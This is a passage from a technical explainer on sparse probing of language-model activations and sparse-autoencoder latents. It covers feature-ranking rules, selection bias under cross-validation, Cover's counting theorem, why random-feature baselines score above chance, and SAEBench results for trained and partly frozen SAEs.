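|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

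The difference of means never scores more than 0.016 below the best rule, and it takes a fraction of a second to compute. L1 weights score lowest of the five rules at $k=1$ and highest at $k=8$. This makes sense because a weight in a large probe reflects what a neuron adds to many others, which is a poor guide to how well it works alone.

Randomly chosen neurons score surprisingly well, but the way they were chosen and scored may have inflated their results. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes only on the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest difference of means, which is half of a layer in their smallest model and a sixteenth in their largest. If they also drew the random neurons from this pool, those neurons had already been selected once. The scores also come from the best layer for each model and task, so each random score is the highest of between 6 and 32, depending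 on the model.

However, this comparison leaves out the ranking step. A random-feature baseline uses the labels to pick the best of many random features, which should give higher scores than picking $k$ features without the labels.

### Searching for a good set

Ranking features and taking the top $k$ does not generally give the best set of $k$. Gurnee and colleagues propose two methods that come closer.

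Adaptive thresholding starts with a large set of features and shrinks it in stages. At each stage it fits a logistic regression with a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties, keeps the features with the largest absolute weights, and refits on those. In the running example, the schedule might go from 1,024 latents to 256, 64, 16, 5 and 1. The researcher gets a probe for every size, and duplicates tend to drop out because the remaining weights change at each refit. But a latent that drops out early can't return, so the final set may not be the best one.

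Optimal sparse probing looks for the best set directly. It trains a support vector machine under the condition that at most $k$ weights are non-zero, minimising the hinge loss

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - y\,(w \cdot z + b)\right), \qquad y \in \{-1, 1\}$$

plus an L2 penalty. The solver uses cutting planes: each set it tries yields an inequality that limits how good any other set can be. When the best loss found so far equals the lowest loss the inequalities allow, the solver has proved that no better set exists, usually without trying them all.

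The proof of optimality is limited in practice. Gurnee and colleagues ran the method on only the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means and stopped it after a minute, a limit it often reached for larger $k$. Even 50 neurons allow about 2.1 million sets of five and 537 million sets of eight. The proof also applies only to the training loss at one chosen L2 penalty, and the set with the lowest training loss isn't necessarily the best on new data. At $k=8$ the optimal method scored slightly below the L1 weights.

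They recommend the difference of means when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for trying many values of $k$, and optimal sparse probing when a formal guarantee is worth the computing time. The difference of means is the usual choice for SAE latents. The newer benchmark variant that Chanin describes, based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, adds an L1 penalty when fitting the weights and sets its strength by cross-validation.

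### A separate probe for every latent

The single-latent metric of Gao and colleagues needs no ranking rule, because it fits a probe to every latent and keeps the best. For latent $i$ with value $z_i$, the probe's probability is $\sigma(wz_i + b)$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$. The score on one task is

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \ln \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\ln\left(1-\sigma(w z_i + b)\right)\right]$$

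The formula in the paper omits the leading minus sign. Without that sign, taking the minimum would select the probe that is most confidently wrong. The SAE's overall score is the average over the 61 tasks, and a lower score is better.

Fitting thousands of probes per task is feasible because each has only two parameters. Gao and colleagues use the Newton-Raphson method, which approximates the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic function, jumps to its minimum and repeats. If $g$ is the vector of first derivatives and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, one step is

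$$\begin{pmatrix} w \\ b \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} w \\ b \end{pmatrix} - H^{-1} g$$

Here $H$ is only a 2 × 2 matrix, so inverting it costs almost nothing, and a few steps are usually enough. Starting from $w = b = 0$ with balanced classes, the first step sets the weight to

$$w = \frac{\bar z_i^{\,\text{nurse}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{other}}}{\text{variance of } z_i}$$

The fit starts from the same difference of means as the simple ranking rule, but corrects for the latent's variance. The method can fail if a latent separates the classes perfectly, because the loss then keeps falling as $w$ grows.

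The values $z_i$ are the latents before the SAE's activation function, so they aren't sparse. Each is the projection of the activation onto one encoder direction, plus a constant, and is non-zero on practically every text. The metric is sparse only in that it uses a single latent. A low loss means that one encoder direction separates the classes well, whether or not the latent would fire on the right texts. Because the metric uses values from before the activation function, the matching random feature is a projection onto a random direction, with no threshold.

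Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-2 small, SAEs with more latents generally scored better. Larger dictionaries may well contain better directions, but the minimum is also taken over more latents. The formula uses one average to fit the probe, choose the latent and report the score. If all three steps use the same texts, noise alone will lower the score somewhat. With 1,000 balanced texts and independent latents unrelated to the label, the best of 16,384 latents would score about 0.009 below the chance level of 0.693, and the best of 16 million about 0.015 below. The effect is small at this sample size but inversely proportional to the number of texts, so with 100 texts it would be about ten times as large.

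### What choosing can do with pure noise

The effect is easier to see with accuracy. Suppose there are 100 training biographies, half of them about nurses, and 16,384 features whose values of 0 or 1 are set by independent coin flips, so none is related to the label. A probe on a single feature can predict "nurse" when the feature is 1 or when it is 0, whichever fits the training data better.

For any one feature, the number of texts where it matches the label follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The chance of at least 70 matches is about 0.000039. Since the probe can reverse its prediction, 30 or fewer matches are just as good, and the chance doubles to about 1 in 12,700. Among 16,384 features, we should therefore expect about 1.3 to reach 70 percent accuracy.

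The exact distribution of the best score follows from the same numbers. If $q_t$ is the chance that one feature gets at least $t$ texts right, counting both directions, then

$$P(\text{best} \ge t) = 1 - (1 - q_t)^{16{,}384}$$

This is 0.95 for $t=69$, 0.72 for $t=70$ and 0.41 for $t=71$. On average, the best feature gets 70.4 percent of the training texts right but only 50 percent of new texts, because its match with the training labels was a coincidence.

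Training accuracy rises with $k$ here, just as it would if five latents jointly represented the concept. The five best features each match the labels on about 69 percent of the training texts, but their mistakes mostly fall on different texts. A majority vote among them would therefore be right on about 82 percent of the training texts, but still on only 50 percent of new ones.

The effect shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training texts. The best coin-flip feature scores about 56 percent with 1,024 texts and about 53 percent with the 4,000 texts of the running example. The number of features matters much less, because the probability that a feature reaches a given score by chance falls steeply as that score rises.

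Unlike coin flips, many latents are correlated with one another, so 16,384 latents amount to fewer independent tries. Many also carry some information about the label, so part of the gain from choosing the best one persists on new data. Random projections of a real activation carry such information too, so scoring them on held-out data removes only the part of the gain that came from chance.

### Why selection belongs inside cross-validation

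Holding out a test set prevents this error as long as researchers don't use the test labels to choose features. The error is easier to make with cross-validation, which researchers use to set the strength of an L1 penalty or the number of features. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the training data into five parts, fit the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until they have used each part once for scoring. They then choose the setting with the best average score.

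If a researcher ranks the latents once on all the training data and cross-validates only the logistic regression, the estimated accuracy can be much too high, because the ranking has already used the held-out labels. In the coin-flip example, the researcher picks the feature that matches 70 of the 100 labels, and those matches are spread over all five parts. In each round, the probe learns the direction of the match from 80 texts and then gets about 14 of the other 20 right. The cross-validated accuracy is therefore 70 percent, even though the feature matches the labels only by chance.

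The researcher can fix this by treating the ranking as part of the training. In each round, they rank all 16,384 features using only the 80 training texts, fit the probe on the top-ranked features and score it on the remaining 20 texts. Different rounds will usually choose different features, and the average accuracy will be close to 50 percent. This requires five rankings instead of one, which is a good reason to rank by the difference of means, since it is faster to compute than mutual information.

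After the shortcut, an untouched test set still gives an unbiased final score, but the settings will be poor. Five coin-flip features would be chosen over one, because five appear to reach 82 percent cross-validated accuracy and one appears to reach 70. The penalty would also be set too weak, because the chosen features seem more reliable than they are. The same applies to any other choice that depends on the labels, such as the layer or the SAE. The effect is probably slight with 4,000 texts, but it could be serious with 100 or fewer, as in some of Kantamneni and colleagues' scarce-data experiments.

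### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Even with selection done properly, a sparse probe could score well on new data either because the ranking put the right features first or because the classifier predicts well even from mediocre ones. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated these two explanations in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* by combining every ranking with every classifier.

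The experiments used multilingual BERT, an older language model whose word vectors have 768 coordinates, called neurons in the paper. The task was to predict grammatical properties of words, such as tense, number and gender, in nine languages and at three layers, which gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer. The experiments compared a linear classifier with one that modelled the neuron values in each class as a Gaussian distribution and chose the most probable class.

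They ranked the neurons in three ways. The first used the size of each neuron's weights in the linear classifier. The second added neurons to the Gaussian classifier one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. The third used the difference between class means. They also reversed each ranking, so that the worst neurons came first, and added a random order. They tested all seven rankings with both classifiers, for 14 pairs in total, using up to 150 neurons.

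In almost half of the 156 cases, all three proper rankings beat the random order, and the random order beat all three reversed rankings. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. In one group, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with neurons in random or even reversed order than the linear classifier was with its own best neurons. In another, the linear classifier with neurons in random or reversed order beat the Gaussian classifier with its best. A researcher who compared only complete methods, each with its own ranking and classifier, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rankings in these cases.

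Across all cases combined, each classifier did significantly better with any of the proper rankings than with random neurons, and significantly better with random neurons than with a reversed ranking. So the rankings did find relevant neurons. But with 10 neurons, the Gaussian classifier was significantly better than the linear one for six of the seven rankings, so most of its advantage did not depend on which neurons it used. Antverg and Belinkov attribute much of this advantage to memorising individual words, because the Gaussian classifier was also better at learning labels they had assigned to words at random.

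Gurnee and colleagues offer optimal sparse probing as an answer to this problem, since a provably best set of features would remove doubt about the quality of the selection. That would work if $k$ were very small and the search were complete. With only 50 candidates and a one-minute limit, however, the search may miss the best set, and even the best set is best only for one particular classifier.

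Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the neurons that a ranking puts first. They shifted the top neurons towards the average values of another class, for instance from masculine to feminine, and checked whether the model then predicted the same word with only that property changed. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the difference-of-means ranking produced this change for 37 percent of words, while setting the same number of neurons to zero produced it for none. The difference-of-means ranking did best in most cases in this experiment, although it had usually come last of the three rankings in probing.

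This is encouraging for the simple rule, but the test probably favours it, because the size of each shift depends on the difference between the class means and the rule selects the neurons where that difference is largest. Setting neurons to zero instead showed no clear difference between the rankings.

Comparison with a random choice can also reveal a bad ranking when there are no labels. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked SAE latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 expected for a random 50. This happened because a single direction accounted for 97 percent of the variance in the activations, and each SAE reconstructed that direction from a different group of latents.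 In Gemma-2-2B, where the variance is less concentrated in one direction, 87 percent of the top latents had a counterpart.

Removing that direction before training made the top latents far more reproducible in the affected models, but the average accuracy of sparse probes over four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Delisle and Tan gave the probes the 20 latents with the highest mutual information with the labels in the training data. Because this ranking uses the labels, it had probably excluded the unstable latents even before the direction was removed.

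## How can random features solve a probing task?

A random direction in activation space is almost never exactly orthogonal to the difference between two classes, so the feature obtained by projecting onto it nearly always carries a little information about the label. How much of this information a probe can use depends mainly on how many random features it is allowed.

### A full set of random features loses nothing

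Suppose a researcher draws 2,304 random directions, as many as the activation has entries, and projects each biography's activation onto all of them. If the directions are the rows of a matrix $R$, the random features are $z = Rx$. A square matrix of independent random numbers has an inverse with probability 1, so the researcher can recover the activation exactly as $x = R^{-1}z$. Any dense probe with weights $w$ then has an equivalent on the random features:

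$$w \cdot x = w \cdot (R^{-1} z) = (R^{-\top} w) \cdot z$$

Here $R^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $R$. In two dimensions, take the directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(1, 0)$, so that $z_1 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1$. A probe that reads only $x_2$ becomes $1.25z_1 - 0.75z_2$. It makes the same predictions but now has two non-zero weights instead of one.

With an L2 penalty, the match is no longer exact because $R$ stretches some directions more than others, so the penalty affects them unequally. Drawing more random directions makes the stretching more even. With 16,384 of them, suitably scaled, $R$ changes the length of any activation by at most about 38 percent, so a penalized dense probe should do about as well on the random features as on the activation.

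A random-feature baseline is therefore uninformative for a dense probe, because it would score about the same as the probe whatever the model represents. The baseline is useful only when the probe is limited to far fewer features than the activation has dimensions.

### How many labelings a linear probe can fit

A dense probe can also fit labels unrelated to the texts. The standard result on this is a counting theorem, usually credited to a 1965 article by the information theorist Thomas Cover. Cover had already proved it in a 1964 technical report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, where he credited several earlier authors.

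Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and give each one of two labels. There are $2^N$ ways to do this. A labeling is separable if some plane through the origin has all the points with one label on one side and all the others on the other side. If no $d$ of the points are linearly dependent, a condition called general position, the number of separable labelings is

$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

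Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one point at a time. Every separable labeling of the first $N$ points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating plane passes through the new point, since a tiny shift of the plane then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for $C(N, d-1)$ labelings, and

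$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1)$$

Three points in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart around the origin, have eight binary labelings, of which $C(3,2) = 6$ are separable by a line through the origin. The other two give all three points the same label, and no line through the origin has all three on one side. With a fourth point in general position, 8 of the 16 labelings are separable.

The share $C(N,d)/2^N$ equals the chance of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. At $N = 2d$ it is exactly one half, and for large $d$ it drops from almost 1 to almost 0 within a narrow range around that point. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random examples per adjustable weight.

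In the running example, the dense probe's bias acts as the weight of one more input that is always 1, so $d = 2{,}305$ and the capacity is 4,610 texts. With the 4,000 training biographies, the probe would fail to separate fewer than one in $10^{20}$ random labelings. With 5,000 biographies, it could separate only about two in 100 million. Labeling every training biography correctly is therefore no evidence that the dense probe has found anything about nurses, because it could almost certainly have done the same with labels assigned by coin flips.

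The theorem doesn't depend on what the features mean. Cover extended it to any fixed list of $d$ measurements of the inputs, including nonlinear ones, provided they put the inputs in general position, so learned latents, random projections and products of coordinates all give the same count.

A sparse probe can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible labelings. With five features and a bias, it can separate at most about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ labelings of 4,000 texts, out of roughly $10^{1204}$. Even a search through all $10^{19}$ or so sets of five latents covers fewer than $10^{36}$. A sparse probe therefore cannot memorize its training set, so when random features do well in one, they must do so for another reason.

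Separating the training labels is also weak evidence that a probe will work on new texts. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some separating planes put it on one side and some put it on the other. With random labels and up to about $2d$ training points, nearly every new point is ambiguous. In high dimensions, it takes about $11d$ training points, or some 25,000 biographies in the example, to reduce the ambiguous share to a tenth. Cover did not account for the tendency of real categories to cluster, which lets a random feature predict the labels of texts it has never been fitted to.

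### One random direction

Suppose that the average activations of the two classes differ by a vector of length $\delta$, and that the texts within each class scatter around their average with the same standard deviation, 1, in every direction. Projecting onto a unit vector $r$ leaves the scatter at 1. The distance between the averages shrinks to $\delta c$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $r$ and the class difference. If the scatter is normal and the classes are equally common, the best threshold has an accuracy of

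$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\,|c|}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sign of $c$ doesn't matter, because the probe can use a negative weight.

For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, $c^2$ averages $1/d$, because the direction's squared cosines with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1 and each has the same average. A typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/48 in 2,304 dimensions. With $\delta = 4$, the direction of the class difference itself gives an accuracy of $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7 percent, while a typical random direction gives 51.7 percent.

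### The best of many

A probe doesn't use a typical random direction, because the ranking step picks the best of thousands. The chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least $c$ with a given one is at most about $e^{-dc^2/2}$. Among $m$ directions, we can expect the best to lie roughly where $m$ times this chance equals 1:

$$m\,e^{-dc^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_{\text{best}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

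The formula slightly overestimates the best direction's cosine because the exponential overstates the chance. For $m = 16{,}384$ and $d = 2{,}304$, the formula gives 0.092, while the exact distribution gives 0.085 in a typical draw. Both values give an accuracy of about 57 percent.

Korznikov and colleagues used the same exponential bound to argue that random directions cannot match a model's features. With 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of them has a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that an SAE whose decoder directions stay near random values must get its results by combining directions rather than by having the right ones. That seems correct for reconstructing activations. But a probe can classify well above chance with a cosine much lower than 0.8, so a dictionary can do respectably on the task without containing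 any direction close to the concept.

They also suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores. The effect is weak in this model because the best cosine is proportional to $\sqrt{\log m}$, so doubling it would require raising $m$ to the fourth power. Going from 16,384 to 73,728 directions raises accuracy by only about half a percentage point. If dictionary size were the only advantage random features had, they would stay close to chance on single-feature probes.

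### Effective dimension

The number of dimensions matters much more. Activations have 2,304 entries, but most of their variation may lie in a much smaller subspace. If the scatter and the class difference both lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, only the part of a random direction inside that subspace affects the projection. That part is a random direction in 50 dimensions, and its length doesn't matter because the probe can rescale its weight.

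The following illustrative values are calculated from the exact distribution of the cosine, not measured on a language model. They assume $\delta = 4$ and equal scatter in every dimension in use. The best cosine is the median over repeated draws of 16,384 directions.

| Dimensions in use | Typical cosine | Accuracy of a typical direction | Best cosine of 16,384 | Accuracy of the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
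| 2,304 | 0.02 | 51.7% | 0.09 | 56.8% |
| 500 | 0.04 | 53.6% | 0.18 | 64.2% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 57.9% | 0.40 | 78.6% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 61.1% | 0.54 | 86.0% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 67.3% | 0.77 | 93.9% |

The ideal direction gives 97.7 percent accuracy in every row. At 50 dimensions the approximate formula is noticeably too high, with a cosine of 0.62 and an accuracy of 89 percent.

Real activations vary a lot in some directions and a little in others, with no sharp cut-off. The number that replaces $d$ can still be worked out. For a random unit vector in 2,304 dimensions, the squared distance between the projected class averages is $\delta^2/2304$ on average, and the variance of the projected scatter is the total variance divided by 2,304. The two factors cancel, so a typical random direction has a separation, in standard deviations, of about $\delta/\sqrt{\text{total variance}}$. If the class difference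 lies along one of the principal axes of the scatter, the ideal direction has a separation of $\delta/\sqrt{\text{variance along that axis}}$. The square of the ratio between them is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\text{total variance}}{\text{variance along the class difference}}$$

The effective dimension is $d$ when variance is equal in all directions. If the class difference lies along an axis with 2 percent of the variance, the effective dimension is 50. If that axis has only 0.01 percent, the effective dimension is 10,000, and random directions do worse than they would with equal variance. The effective dimension therefore depends on the task as well as the layer. Random features work well for properties that lie along the directions in which activations vary most, and poorly for those along directions with little variance.

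Measurements by Delisle and Tan fit this picture. They tried to predict several quantities from one-dimensional projections of a model's activations, including surprisal, which measures how improbable the model finds a token. In Gemma-2-2B, the dominant direction, along which activations vary most, explained 15.3 percent of the variation in surprisal. The 95th percentile of 32 random directions was 15.8 percent. That figure fell to 1.6 percent when they allowed only random directions perpendicular to the dominant one, so the random directions had evidently predicted surprisal through their overlap with it.

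The result was different for the frequency of the current token, because the dominant direction explained only 0.5 percent of it. The better random directions explained 5.1 percent, which rose to 8.1 percent once they were perpendicular to the dominant direction, because that direction had only been adding noise here.

The 8.1 percent also gives a rough estimate of the effective dimension. All 2,304 coordinates together explained about 94 percent of token frequency. If the activations varied equally in all directions, the 95th percentile for a random direction would be about 0.16 percent. The measured value is about fifty times higher, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 45. This estimate is crude, since it comes from 32 directions and concerns a property of single tokens rather than whole texts, but it suggests that the row for 50 dimensions is plausible.

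The dominant direction's share of the variance depends on which tokens the researcher includes. In the same model, it held 77 percent of the variance over all tokens in texts of up to 128 tokens, but only 15 percent once Delisle and Tan left out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. The direction carries almost no information about what a text says. On four text-classification tasks with two to six classes, a probe on that direction alone averaged 40 percent accuracy, little better than guessing, while a dense probe averaged 86 percent with or without the direction. A researcher who included the special tokens could therefore get a random baseline that is too weak on such tasks.

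### Several random features

If a probe may use $k$ random features at right angles to one another, with cosines $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the best weights are proportional to the cosines. The combined direction then has the cosine

$$\sqrt{c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots + c_k^2}$$

with the class difference. If the cosines are about equal, this is $\sqrt{k}$ times a single one. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so five of them should more than double the separation.

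The actual gain is slightly smaller, because the fifth-best direction is not as good as the best. With the same separation of 4 and 16,384 directions to choose from, using five features instead of one raises the accuracy from 57 to about 64 percent in 2,304 dimensions. In 50 dimensions, the chosen directions overlap more because they all point partly along the class difference, but the accuracy still rises from 86 to about 95 percent, within three points of the ideal.

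In this model, the class difference is a single direction, but a researcher could easily mistake the rise in score from 86 to 95 percent for evidence that the model had split the concept into a few parts, each with its own latent. Chanin's SAE also did much better on the real benchmark with five latents than with one. The concepts may be split there, but the improvement alone isn't evidence of it, because features that are each weakly and independently related to the label would also produce an improvement.

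The combined cosine grows with the square root of $k$, which is slow when the individual cosines are small. Reaching 90 percent accuracy in 2,304 dimensions requires a combined cosine of 0.64. That takes about 950 random directions without selection, or about 180 if the researcher picks the best from 16,384, assuming enough data to set the weights accurately. A single well-aligned latent could reach the same accuracy.

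An experiment on clinical trials suggests the same thing. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used an L1-penalized regression to predict properties of a trial from a language model's activations on its protocol, and compared SAE latents with random projections whose negative values were set to zero. To predict trial size, the regression kept 107 SAE latents but 408 random directions. The comparison is rough, because the number of features the regression keeps also depends on the strength of the penalty and the number of candidates. Still, we would expect it to need more random features to make up for their weaker alignment.

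How the features are chosen matters at least as much as how many there are. On their four classification tasks, Delisle and Tan also trained probes on 20 SAE latents picked at random from those that were active. In Gemma-2-2B, these probes averaged 48 percent, compared with about 81 percent for probes trained on 20 latents chosen using the labels.

### Why the gain survives on new texts

A random direction, unlike a coin-flip feature, can still be useful on new texts. The researcher draws the direction at random, but its angle to the class difference in the activations is fixed after that, so new biographies of nurses will be shifted along that direction just as the training biographies were.

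Some of the apparent gain is still luck, because the researcher has to estimate the class averages from a finite sample. With 4,000 balanced training texts, the estimated distance between two projected averages has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{4000}$, or 0.03. The true distances vary more than that from one direction to the next, with a standard deviation of 4/48, or 0.08. So the ranking mostly reflects real differences between directions:

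| Training texts | Accuracy of the chosen direction on training texts | Accuracy on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 67% | about 53% |
| 4,000 | about 57% | about 56% |

These figures are again for 2,304 dimensions and a separation of 4. Most of the advantage on the training set disappears with 100 texts, but nearly all of it remains with 4,000. More training data removes the advantage of coin-flip features but slightly helps random directions, because the ranking finds the best-aligned direction more reliably.

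### Separation, pooling and thresholds

A larger difference between the classes helps random features more than it helps the ideal direction, which soon has no room left to improve. In 50 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions and the ideal one compare as follows:

| Separation $\delta$ | Best random direction | Ideal direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 84% |
| 4 | 86% | 98% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% |

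At a separation of 8, accuracy alone barely distinguishes a feature that matches the concept from the best of a set of random features. Any difference between the classes can increase $\delta$, including surface cues unrelated to the concept.

Averaging over tokens increases the separation too. It leaves the difference between the class averages unchanged but cancels much of the variation from token to token. Suppose that 5 percent of the variance within a class is common to all the tokens of a text and the rest is independent. Averaging 128 tokens then leaves a variance of

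$$0.05 + \frac{0.95}{128} \approx 0.057$$

so the standard deviation falls to 0.24 and the separation grows about fourfold. Two classes that are only 1 standard deviation apart on single tokens end up 4.2 apart after averaging. In 50 dimensions, this takes the best random direction from 61 to 87 percent. If more of the variance is common to the whole text, the gain is smaller.

Thresholds make random features less useful for probing. Without one, a random direction is active far more often than an SAE latent. *SAE-Audit* notes that about half of its random directions had a positive value on any token, because a random direction points towards the activation as often as away from it. Reducing this to 38 active features out of 16,384 requires a threshold about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the projection is normally distributed over tokens and the class shifts all tokens slightly,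 a feature that is set to zero below this threshold keeps about 15 percent of the separation between classes that it would have without the threshold. The loss should be smaller if the difference between the classes comes from a few tokens with extreme values, such as the names of hospital wards, since those tokens pass the threshold.

### Drawing directions from the activations' own covariance

The simplest way to draw the random directions is to make every direction equally likely. Researchers can also draw them from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so that they tend to point where the activations vary most.

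Whether drawing random features from the covariance helps depends on which axis the classes differ along. Suppose 50 axes have a variance of 10 each and the other 2,254 have a variance of 0.1 each. If the classes differ along one of the 50 large axes, drawing from the covariance lowers the effective dimension from about 73 to 50, a modest improvement. If they differ along one of the small axes, it raises the effective dimension from about 7,000 to about 500,000, which makes random features useless.

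Korznikov and colleagues tried both methods, and neither was consistently better. The clearest test is their SAE with frozen random encoder directions, since the encoder determines what a latent responds to. They trained it in six settings, using two SAE designs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. Drawing from the covariance gave lower accuracy in all six settings when the probe used five latents, and in five of the six when it used one. When they froze the decoder instead, drawing from the covariance gave higher five-latent accuracy in three settings and lower accuracy in the other three, though the SAE had failed to learn anything in one of the settings where accuracy was lower.

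A single dominant direction may explain the encoder's poor results. If it accounts for most of the variance, most vectors drawn from the covariance will point roughly along it, and so along one another. A dictionary of 73,728 such vectors then provides far fewer than 73,728 distinct features to try on the task.

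## What do random features score on current benchmarks?

On SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, a probe that uses the best of tens of thousands of random features labels about 64 to 72 percent of texts correctly. With the best five, it gets 73 to 81 percent. Fully trained SAEs score 70 to 81 percent with one latent and 84 to 90 percent with five. Guessing gives 50 percent. Korznikov and colleagues measured these scores, and Chanin found a very similar gap on another SAE. Despite the similar results, Korznikov and colleagues write that random baselines match trained SAEs, while Chanin reports that a random SAE scores well below a trained one.

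### Sparse probing and sae-probes

SAEBench's original sparse probing test applies the procedure from the nurse example to five kinds of data: professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. The headline score is the average test accuracy over all tasks. One of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained reconstructed nothing. It scored 0.500 with one latent and with five, which confirms that 0.5 is the chance level here.

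The developers added sae-probes, the variant based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, after publishing the benchmark. It reports AUC and F1 as well as accuracy. Chanin expects its results to depend less on the choice of datasets, because it averages over so many tasks, and less on how the probe is trained, because it cross-validates the L1 penalty.

Chanin ran both tests on four public SAEs, five times each. The average accuracies were:

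| SAE | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | sae-probes, 1 latent | sae-probes, 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.756 | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.782 | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.785 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.700 | 0.822 | 0.690 | 0.724 |

Going from one latent to five adds 9 to 13 percentage points on the original test but only 3 or 4 on sae-probes. The increase therefore depends heavily on the tasks and the fitting method, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of how far the SAE has split concepts.

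The larger Gemma dictionary also scores no better than the smaller one, so dictionary size alone doesn't seem to inflate the scores much.

### Three partly frozen SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They tested two main SAE designs. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK keeps only the largest latent values across a batch of tokens, so that the average number kept per token equals a chosen value. The detailed comparisons use an L0 of 160.

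An ordinary SAE starts with random encoder and decoder directions, and training adjusts both. The three baselines start from the same kind of random values and see the same data in the same order, but part of the SAE cannot learn:

| Baseline | Encoder directions | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | Random and fixed | Learned |
| Frozen decoder | Learned | Random and fixed |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Learned | Random at the start, then held close to it |

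With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random direction, and training can change only the latent's firing threshold and what the latent adds to the reconstruction. With a frozen decoder, each latent adds a fixed random direction to the reconstruction, but training can change what makes the latent fire.

The soft-frozen decoder needs an extra step after each training update, in which the program finds any decoder direction whose cosine with its starting value has fallen below 0.8 and moves it back to that limit. Korznikov and colleagues introduced this baseline after noticing how little an ordinary SAE's decoder moved early in training. After 5 percent of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 86 percent at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to where they had started.

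Training can still align a direction substantially with a concept while keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. At that limit, the direction is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular one, which training can choose. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any concept, whereas the best of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09 in a space of this size. Calling the trained directions "near random" is thus misleading about what the dictionary can express, although it fairly describes their angle from the starting directions.

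For probing, though, the decoder matters only indirectly, because the encoder and the thresholds set the latents' values. So of the three, only the frozen encoder gives the probe random features in the sense used here. The other two give it features that training has shaped. Their encoder directions may stay fairly close to the random decoder directions, since it helps if a latent fires when its own direction is present, but training doesn't require this.

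Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit on the soft-frozen decoder from 0.8 to 0.95, so the decoder could move about half as far. Variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but one-latent probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, less than the spread between training runs. If the decoder's freedom to move had kept the probing score up, we would expect a larger drop.

### How the frozen SAEs score

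For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the BatchTopK design, the trained SAE scores 0.721 with one latent and 0.849 with five. The best frozen SAE scores 0.692 and 0.797. The table gives these figures for all six combinations of layer and design, along with the frozen encoder whose directions were drawn uniformly:

| Layer and design | Trained, 1 latent | Best frozen, 1 latent | Frozen encoder, 1 latent | Trained, 5 latents | Best frozen, 5 latents | Frozen encoder, 5 latents |
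|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12, BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.638 | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 12, JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.843 | 0.790 | 0.747 |
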